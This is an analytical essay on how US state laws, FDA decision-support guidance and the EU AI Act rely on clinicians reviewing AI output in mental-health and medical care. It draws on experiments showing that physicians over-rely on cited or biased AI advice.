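An AI-generated treatment plan is lawful only with "review and approval", and the Act defines neither word. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the therapist to return to the transcript or record what she changed. A therapist who compares the draft with her notes, removes an unsuitable goal and approves the plan after twenty minutes has arguably complied, but so has one who scrolls to the end and clicks a button. The department could claim that the second therapist never really reviewed the plan, but it would need evidence, such as a software log showing that the document was open for four seconds.

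There are sensible reasons to leave the term open. A fixed minimum would be too long for some plans and too short for others, and licensing boards often judge professional conduct by general standards. Full responsibility also gives therapists a reason to be careful. But the students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed wrong alerts even though they had a drug reference to check against, and a therapist has no such reference for the right goals for a particular client.

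The Act therefore combines bans with a review requirement. If therapists obey the bans on therapeutic chatbots and emotion detection, errors from those tools can't reach clients, even if the therapists are tired or trust AI too readily. But how well the rule on treatment plans protects clients depends on how well therapists review the plans AI generates.

### Other states

Rhode Island's law, in force since 22 June 2026, copies the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word, according to a survey published by an app company (Moen, 2026, *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Like the Illinois Act, it requires written informed consent before a therapist uses AI on recorded sessions. Vermont passed its own version the same month, which bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it.

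Nevada's law focuses on how companies present and design AI. Since July 2025, a company there may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. That wording might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, which can discuss depression without being specifically programmed for treatment. The law also bars clinicians from using AI in direct care and schools from using it as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, compared with $10,000 in Illinois.

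Tennessee's law is a single sentence on advertising. It forbids anyone to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one, and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. A company could apparently comply by changing its advertisements and leaving the product as it is. But Moen reports that individuals can sue under Tennessee's consumer protection law, so a client harmed by a falsely advertised chatbot doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act, whereas the Illinois Act gives individuals no right to sue.

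Published counts of these states differ. Moen counts six, including Utah, which allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and Utah as the first states, followed by Colorado, Maine and Tennessee. Only Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee appear in all three lists, and "ban" overstates Tennessee's rule, which covers advertising.

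Some of the disagreement comes from method, since Moen includes only laws read in an official source. Laws on companion chatbots, which are products for ongoing personal conversation, also make the count less clear. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws, including Colorado and Rhode Island, whose laws take effect in 2027. These laws commonly aim to prevent false claims about licensed professional services, so a list of AI therapy laws could reasonably include or omit them. A therapist therefore learns little from a state's presence on a list, because the listed law could limit clinical work or regulate advertisements.

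### California's veto

California's legislature passed a bill with the same short title as the Illinois Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The bill, SB 903 by Senator Steve Padilla, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Padilla wanted AI to be available for administrative work and to support clinicians, but not to practise psychotherapy, as Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*.

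The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, was in several ways more permissive than the Illinois Act.

| Issue | Illinois Act | California's SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Outside the definition of a licensed professional | Inside it |
| Form of consent | Written or electronic | Spoken or written, with an entry in the client's record |
| AI that communicates therapeutically with clients | Banned | Allowed with review and approval, or if federal regulators had cleared the tool for that use and it met health privacy law |
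| Detecting emotions | Banned | Allowed with review and approval |
| Software that an employer requires | No special rule | Employer responsible for lawful deployment; some protection for the therapist |
| Sanctions | Up to $10,000 per violation | Remedies available to licensing boards |

SB 903 would have settled some of the questions that the Illinois Act leaves open. Patients who refused to let AI record them would have kept their rights to care. Without prior approval, AI could have advised someone with serious concerns to speak to a licensed professional. Therapists whose employer effectively required an AI tool would have been safe from discipline under the bill for violations that came solely from a feature outside their control. But the bill also used the phrase "review and approval", and didn't define it. For a chatbot, the phrase could have meant approving every message before the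 client saw it or approving the program once in advance. In the first case the chatbot would save little time, and in the second nobody would catch a dangerous reply.

Governor Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, as Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He objected, for example, to the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on protecting professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

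The objection about screening has some merit. Under SB 903, AI could have given people a standard questionnaire, scored it and sent the score to a professional without prior approval. It could not have used the score to decide how urgently someone needed care. If a clinic screened 1,000 people a month and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours a month. Yet the most dangerous mistake in screening is to rank a suicidal person as not urgent, and a clinic that reviews only the urgent cases will never see that mistake. A narrower bill could have required review of a random sample of low-priority results and of every answer that mentioned suicide, though this would still miss some people.

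Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions the law reserves for licensed professionals. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override such software from retaliation, because he thought it would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. Bihorac points out that naming the clinician as the one who decides doesn't settle what happens when they resist a system the institution has bought.

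### Safety, jobs and access to care

Supporters' main argument for the Illinois Act was safety. The IDFPR announcement cites a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. A single test with an invented user shows that this can happen, but not how often. Because the chatbot was working without a clinician, the example supports the ban on selling AI as a therapist better than it supports the limits on licensed therapists, who could read such a reply before a client did.

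The announcement also lists protecting therapists' jobs as a benefit. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers worked on the Act with the department, and the chapter's director of legislative affairs called it a win for "public protection and professional integrity". As with the professional bodies' guidance, the profession's interest in the Act is a reason to ask for better evidence than an anecdote.

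Critics can object that the Act reduces access to care. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. For someone who can't find a therapist, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The Illinois Act rules out therapeutic chatbots that a therapist sets up and monitors but probably leaves general-purpose chatbots available, so people could end up with the less supervised option. According to Orrick, the Act also goes further than other recent efforts in ways that matter for health care innovation.

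Supporters can answer that wider access is useful only if the product helps people. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of *SB 903* (2026) that companion chatbots claiming to give therapeutic advice had led to tragic outcomes in some cases. The Act also allows uses of AI that could increase human care. If AI saves a therapist ten minutes on each of 25 notes a week, the therapist gains about four hours, enough to see perhaps four more clients. Some of that time would have to go to checking the notes, and employers might not use the rest for appointments.

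The access objection is most convincing for a chatbot with good evidence that it works. The Illinois Act has no exception for such a chatbot, so a therapist could not use it for therapeutic communication even if its trial results were excellent. SB 903's exception for tools cleared by federal regulators would meet much of this objection while keeping untested products out. It would do less for people who need help before a cleared tool exists.

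### Enforcement and compliance

Neither the department's announcement nor Orrick's analysis gives figures on enforcement or compliance. Both date from August 2025, the month the Act took effect, so they could not show whether therapists changed their practice. The Act doesn't require the department to publish its investigations or therapists to report the tools they use. Even a count of fines would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean either that therapists follow the law or that violations aren't reported.

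The consent rule is the easiest part to check, because an inspector can compare a clinic's recordings with its signed forms. To check for emotion detection, someone would have to examine the software and its notes. To find out whether therapists review treatment plans, the department could ask a few clinics for both the drafts and the approved versions. If almost every draft was approved unchanged, either the drafts were very good or the therapists were not reading them closely. A second clinician could read a sample to find out which.

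## The US rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis of AI advice

While Illinois uses review to limit what therapists may do with AI, US federal law uses it to decide which software the government regulates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, so its makers don't have to meet device requirements such as clearance or approval before sale. To qualify, the software must allow clinicians to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

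### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

The exemption is in a section of the federal device law that govinfo publishes. It covers software whose maker intends it to:

1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
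3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a device. The first two concern the data it uses. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies a clinician's written report of an abnormal heart rhythm as medical information, but the electrical trace behind it as a pattern. Software that uses the report to list possible treatments can be exempt. Software that analyses the trace is a device, however clearly it explains its output, and so is AI that analyses X-rays or pathology slides.

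The third criterion requires that the advice go to health care professionals. FDA includes psychologists and clinical social workers in that group, along with physicians and nurses. Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify, so a company can't exempt a treatment chatbot for clients by adding references to its answers.

The fourth criterion gives "advisory" a legal meaning, as two of FDA's examples show. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and the other ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way. Both are for non-urgent decisions by clinicians with the time and training to assess the studies. The cancer software provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression software does none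 of this, so a psychiatrist cannot work out where its recommendations came from. That makes it a device, even if the recommendations are just as good.

The criterion depends on what the maker intends and provides, not on what clinicians do. Exempt software does not become a device because a doctor accepts the top-ranked drug every time without opening a study. FDA can demand evidence from the maker if clinicians can't see the basis for the software's advice, but otherwise the law in effect leaves the checking to clinicians. The government can bring exempt software back under device rules if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first publish the proposal and allow at least 30 days for comment.

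There is a sensible case for this exemption, because doctors already consult textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator has cleared, and software that finds the right page of a guideline does a similar job. The exemption also rewards makers for showing their sources. But it protects patients only if clinicians can recognise a bad recommendation by reviewing its basis.

### What the software should tell the clinician

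FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information, in the software or in its labelling (the written material that comes with it):

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, how to obtain that data, why it matters and how good it must be;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the software, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
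- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The third item should let clinicians judge whether the results apply to their own patients. In another of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The maker states the software's purpose, users and outputs. Despite this information and the large training set, the software is still a device because clinicians can't tell which details from the record it uses, how breast density and ethnicity varied across the training cases, or which variables drove a particular recommendation.

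The fourth item comes closest to helping with an individual error, but it helps less when only some of the data is missing, as with the patient whose methotrexate was not in the practice's records. Software could easily flag an empty medication list, but a list with eight of a patient's nine medicines looks complete.

None of these items is compulsory. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and makers may satisfy the statute in other ways. FDA asks them to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading users. It also says that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no pass mark. European Union rules also rely on instructions for use as part of regulating a tool, while in the US good information can exempt a tool from device regulation.

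### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version on 29 January. It did not seek public comment before issuing the 2026 version. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size, although FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time.

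| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| Risk scores | Fail the third criterion | FDA extends the same leniency to some, such as a score for future cardiovascular events |
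| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | Mainly a reason for limits under the third criterion | A reason for limits under the fourth criterion |
| Describing the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The change on single recommendations matters most to software makers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the old policy seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. Now software can suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) concludes that such software can count as a non-device, but Covington points out that FDA still treats it as failing the third criterion and is choosing not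 to enforce the rules. FDA could therefore reverse the policy without a change in the law.

The FDA doesn't explain how a maker should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. In one of its examples, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself will often determine whether they are. If it rules out the correct diagnosis, the doctor will see only an incorrect one.

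Little has changed in practice for urgent decisions. The 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* already put the limit on time-critical decisions under both the third and fourth criteria. Covington describes FDA as moving the limit from the third to the fourth, but the agency mostly removed a duplicate. An alarm for sepsis is still a device, and so is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. FDA is lenient toward longer-range predictions from the same data, but it has not said at what point between those two time frames a decision stops being time-critical.

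FDA's guidance moved the discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, as Cooley reports. Under the fourth criterion, FDA defines automation bias, warns that urgency increases it, and says it considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis of the advice. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, which would give makers more freedom, but this is accurate only for the third criterion.

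Some of the confusion may come from the drafting. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) noted that the first January version contained a leftover statement that time-critical software fails the third criterion. FDA deleted such references in a correction three weeks later, but several examples in the corrected version still give "Criterion 3 or 4" as the reason urgent software is a device.

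In 2022 FDA warned that people are more likely to accept a single output than to weigh a list of options. The 2026 guidance keeps the general concern about automation bias but drops this warning, which would have been hard to reconcile with the new leniency for single recommendations. Cooley also criticises FDA for supporting its concern with only one paper, from 2004. The criticism is fair, but it is a weak reason to doubt the bias, given later experiments such as the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues.

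The guidance names AI techniques only once, in a list of methods that a maker might summarise, and doesn't explain how an LLM could meet the fourth criterion. When software applies a guideline, its basis is the guideline and the patient facts that match it, and a clinician can read both. An LLM's answer comes from a calculation over billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Instead, the maker can offer citations to passages that the system retrieved and displays beside the answer.

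### A test of citations with 46 physicians

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, an assistant for dermatology questions. For this experiment, CORA searched clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. If it rated the evidence as insufficient, it reworded the query and searched again, up to three rounds in total. An LLM then received the ten best passages, answered from them and listed the ones it had used.

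The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries. All did some dermatology work, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

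This setting favoured independent review because the physicians had formed their own view first, as Cooper and colleagues advise psychologists to do, and had to rate the passages before they could continue. The FDA's criterion requires only that the software make such a review possible.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They changed 110 answers from wrong to correct and 23 from correct to wrong. Another 498 answers stayed correct and 105 stayed wrong.

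### Two measures of reliance

Overall accuracy combines accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, so Chanda and colleagues measured the two separately. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

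| Measure | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance: switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Relative self-reliance: kept own correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians almost always kept their correct answer if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if one did.

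When advice appeared to be supported, the physicians were more willing to change their answers and had difficulty telling good advice from bad. With apparent support, they accepted 77% of correct advice and abandoned their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Without it, the figures were 34% and 8%.

The physicians' response to citations was reasonable, because citations did help indicate whether CORA was correct. Chanda and colleagues took a majority vote on 192 questions that three physicians had each rated. CORA answered 92.9% correctly when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% when none did. In the disagreements where either CORA or the physician was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such disagreements, so physicians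 would have scored higher by deferring to it more often.

A wrong answer can come with a cited passage that seems to support it. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. For example, a doctor might ask which treatment is safest in pregnancy, and the software might recommend a drug and cite a guideline passage on how well it works. The passage is accurate, but it isn't evidence about safety in pregnancy. Busy readers can easily miss this gap, and those who don't already know the answer may not realize it exists.

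### Physicians as a check on CORA

The earlier formula for errors after review can also be applied to this study. Its counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and right in 644. The physicians ended up with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644. After their review, 128 answers were wrong, compared with 92 for CORA alone. Chanda and colleagues likewise report that the assisted physicians did not do better than CORA.

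This weakens the assumption that a qualified person who sees the software's sources will make the result safer than the software's answer alone. It doesn't mean that a clinic should remove the doctor. The written questions contained all the facts needed to answer them, whereas a real patient may mention a symptom that is not in the record, and a doctor can examine the skin. The calculation also counts every error equally.

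### What the experiment leaves open

The study did not randomise how supportive the citations were, so it can't prove that apparent support caused physicians to abandon correct answers. Physicians who already doubted an answer may have been more inclined both to see support in a passage and to switch. Difficult questions could also have made both more likely. The groups of 23 and 25 are small, but the confidence intervals for the two rates (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

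The improvement in accuracy has a similar problem, since some of the 110 corrections might have happened without CORA. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, and no comparison group simply reconsidered its answers or used ordinary reference works.

Other features of the study's design could have biased the results in either direction. The physicians couldn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, although the FDA wants makers to identify their sources. They might have been more trusting if they had seen a respected name, or more careful if they had seen an old date. They were also told not to use other resources, so a doctor with doubts couldn't check the advice elsewhere.

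The questions favoured CORA because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which it had classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient, 2,207 of the 4,855 in their collection. For questions like the other 55%, software in a clinic would have to report that it had found too little evidence or answer anyway, possibly with much weaker citations.

The LLM was Llama-4 Scout, an older model with downloadable weights. Chanda and colleagues chose it because a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed. On the 2,207 questions, CORA reached 93.0% with GPT-5, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but their arguments for the remaining ones may be more convincing.

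### Explanations that showed the fault

Citations can make a wrong answer look right, but an older experiment tested explanations that exposed the software's mistake. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the trial took place in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

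Standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided baseline. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

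These models were much simpler than today's LLMs, and their explanations highlighted parts of the data instead of giving reasons in words. A sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on bone density" might have worked better. Still, the fourth criterion assumes that clinicians can reject advice when they are shown that its basis is faulty, and in this experiment accurate explanations did not lead them to do so.

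Chanda and colleagues summarise related studies with similar results. Explanations that marked regions of an X-ray made radiologists quicker to defer to the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Among people without expertise, citations increased reported trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Another study found that LLMs' medical citations often failed to support the accompanying claims and sometimes contradicted them. These findings do not make hiding the basis a better policy, because without sources, the physicians who rejected CORA's unsupported answers would have lost a useful warning.

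Training might help clinicians read such evidence more critically, and software makers could also change their designs. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that warns when its search found little, distinguishes sources that prove the answer from those that only match the topic, and prompts for an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Distinguishing sources in this way would have helped with the pregnancy example, but it relies on the software to assess its own evidence, which it could also get wrong.

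### Time to review

The FDA excludes urgent uses because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In each round, they assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown. In the AI round, the screen also showed which cells the software had detected and examples that explained its reasoning, so the experts could see some of the basis for its advice.

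The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts changed 38 judgements from right to wrong after seeing wrong advice and 29 from wrong to right after seeing right advice. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the true percentages on average. Its predictions were highly accurate for only about half the images.

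These harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, occurring in 19 of the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it. With only 38 reversals, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency. The estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the assessments, the experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were rushed. These results partly support FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias.

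The 38 reversals amount to about 7% of all AI-assisted assessments. The equivalent rate in the study by Chanda and colleagues is only 2.3%, because physicians abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions. But this mistake was possible in just 48 cases, and physicians made it in 35% of them. A hospital that looked only at the 2.3% could conclude that its doctors resist bad advice well, when the rate is low because they rarely received any.

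FDA's approach to time also has a practical weakness, because the agency considers whether the maker intends the software for urgent decisions but not how rushed its users are. A tool that ranks arthritis treatments wouldn't count as time-critical, but a doctor with eight minutes per patient may have only thirty seconds to look at it. In its examples of exempt software, FDA expects clinicians to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice. The maker can't guarantee either, and the guidance doesn't cover the clinics that set appointment lengths.

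### Could FDA test for independent review?

The FDA already mentions usability testing, which could include a direct test of the fourth criterion. A maker would give clinicians a set of vignettes with some wrong recommendations, show the basis exactly as the product displays it, and measure how often they keep a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues want researchers to report results separately for cases in which the clinician and the software disagree, especially those in which the software is wrong. That would be a considerable change, since they cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care in which more than 95% used accuracy as the main measure.

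A software maker could object that the statute requires only that software be intended to enable review, not that clinicians review the basis of its advice well. On this reading, complete and readable sources are enough, and a doctor who misjudges them is responsible for the mistake. FDA could answer that a display that regularly leads doctors to accept wrong advice doesn't enable them to review it. The guidance doesn't settle this, since it recommends what information to provide but sets no standard for how well clinicians must use it.

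A reliable test also needs many wrong recommendations, and accurate software produces too few. If a maker planted errors in the advice for half of 20 vignettes and tested ten clinicians, it would get 100 responses to bad advice, about twice the 48 that Chanda and colleagues obtained from 736 decisions. Some of those responses would not count, because some clinicians would have answered wrongly without the software. Clinicians who see that half the advice is wrong will also probably become more suspicious than they would be at work, so their scores would show how well they can review the software when they expect it to fail.

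## The European Union's rules on instructions and oversight

In the US, software can be exempt from device regulation if it shows clinicians the basis for its advice. The European Union instead requires the makers of regulated tools to provide information. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI across the economy, but most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many diagnostic tools.

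The Act splits those duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider, normally the maker, must write the instructions for use and design the tool so that people can oversee it. According to the definition quoted by VDE, a German technology association, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In health care this is usually a hospital or practice, but a psychologist working alone is also a deployer. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

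### What the maker has to supply

Article 13 requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, sets out the minimum contents. Among other things, the maker has to state:

- the tool's purpose;
- the accuracy it reached in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change this;
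- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how well it performs for specific groups of people;
- what input data it needs and how to interpret its output;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the maintenance it needs, including software updates.

Some of these items apply only "when appropriate", and the maker is the first to judge when that is. One of them is performance for specific groups, which covers only groups on whom the maker intends the tool to be used. A maker of software for adults might therefore give separate figures for people over 80, but would have no clear duty to give any for children.

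The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

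For most advisory tools, being able to disregard the output matters more than a stop button, because nothing happens until a clinician acts. But software that reorders a radiologist's worklist can push an urgent scan to the bottom before anyone has looked at it, so the hospital needs a way to turn it off.

### What the hospital or practice has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the tool according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it suits the tool's purpose. They must also monitor the tool in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform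 the maker or distributor and the authorities.

The authority requirement should protect a clinician's freedom to reject the output. "Support" could include enough time, but the article doesn't specify this and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). Many diagnostic tools are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so the article does not require hospitals to tell patients about them.

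The Act also contains a duty of AI literacy, which applies to every AI system, including note-taking tools and general-purpose chatbots. It originally required makers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

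A counselling practice could probably comply by giving its staff a suitable short course, without testing what they learned. The amendment does not change Article 26's stricter requirement that high-risk tools have competent overseers.

### Which clinical tools are high-risk

A tool can be high-risk because of the product law that covers it or because its use is listed in Annex III. The first route covers most diagnostic software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions for this route. The AI must be a product covered by one of the listed safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws include the Medical Device Regulation, which generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

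The AI Act uses the device law's risk classes without changing them. Makers can handle both laws within one system of risk and quality management. But the 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, which must not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals will keep their duties even if the Commission reduces those of makers.

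Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component without such a purpose can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The draft guidelines count serious psychological trauma as harm to health. In a regulated app for treating depression, a module that screens for suicidal messages would be a safety component, but one that books appointments normally would not.

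The Annex III list includes emergency patient triage and emotion recognition. Software that infers a client's mood from their voice is therefore high-risk in the EU, whereas in Illinois a therapist may not use it at all. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a voice or face, so the definition doesn't cover software that infers mood from typed messages.

Much of what counsellors use falls outside the high-risk class. A tool that only records a session and drafts the note generally isn't a medical device, because it has no medical purpose. Adding a suggested diagnosis probably makes it one. A chatbot sold for general wellbeing usually isn't a medical device either, even if a bad reply could do serious harm, because the first route into the high-risk class depends on whether a listed product law applies. A psychologist who pastes case notes into a general-purpose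 chatbot and asks for a diagnosis will probably find no instructions for that use, because it isn't part of the maker's stated purpose.

Makers of chatbots outside the high-risk class must still ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This and related duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

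### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply to any tool. The amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for medical devices.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
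| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for medical devices that are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A maker that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

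An older tool is exempt from the new requirements if its maker sold at least one unit of the same model before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could buy an X-ray tool in 2032 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the clinic nor the maker would have high-risk duties under the Act, though device law would still apply. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often, but it gives makers a reason to put off redesigns that would improve their tools.

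Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the Act protects patients too little could also object to the delay, since it leaves patients without these safeguards for longer.

### How one instruction gets lost

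Suppose the maker of software that flags enlarged hearts on chest X-rays has tested it only on adults. The instructions should say "not validated in patients under 18". *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* shows why this limit matters. In the study, models trained for this task on four sets of adult X-rays were tested on healthy children. Among those under 11, the younger the children were, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart (the correlation with age was −0.93). Adjusting the contrast and quality of the images did not solve the problem.

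The maker may never pass the warning on. Its test file may include only adult patients while the stated purpose refers to "patients" without mentioning age. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, which covered US devices of all kinds, found that 16 of 101 had labels that did not mention age. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counted AI devices with such labels as authorised for adults only, but a radiologist could equally assume that there was no age limit.

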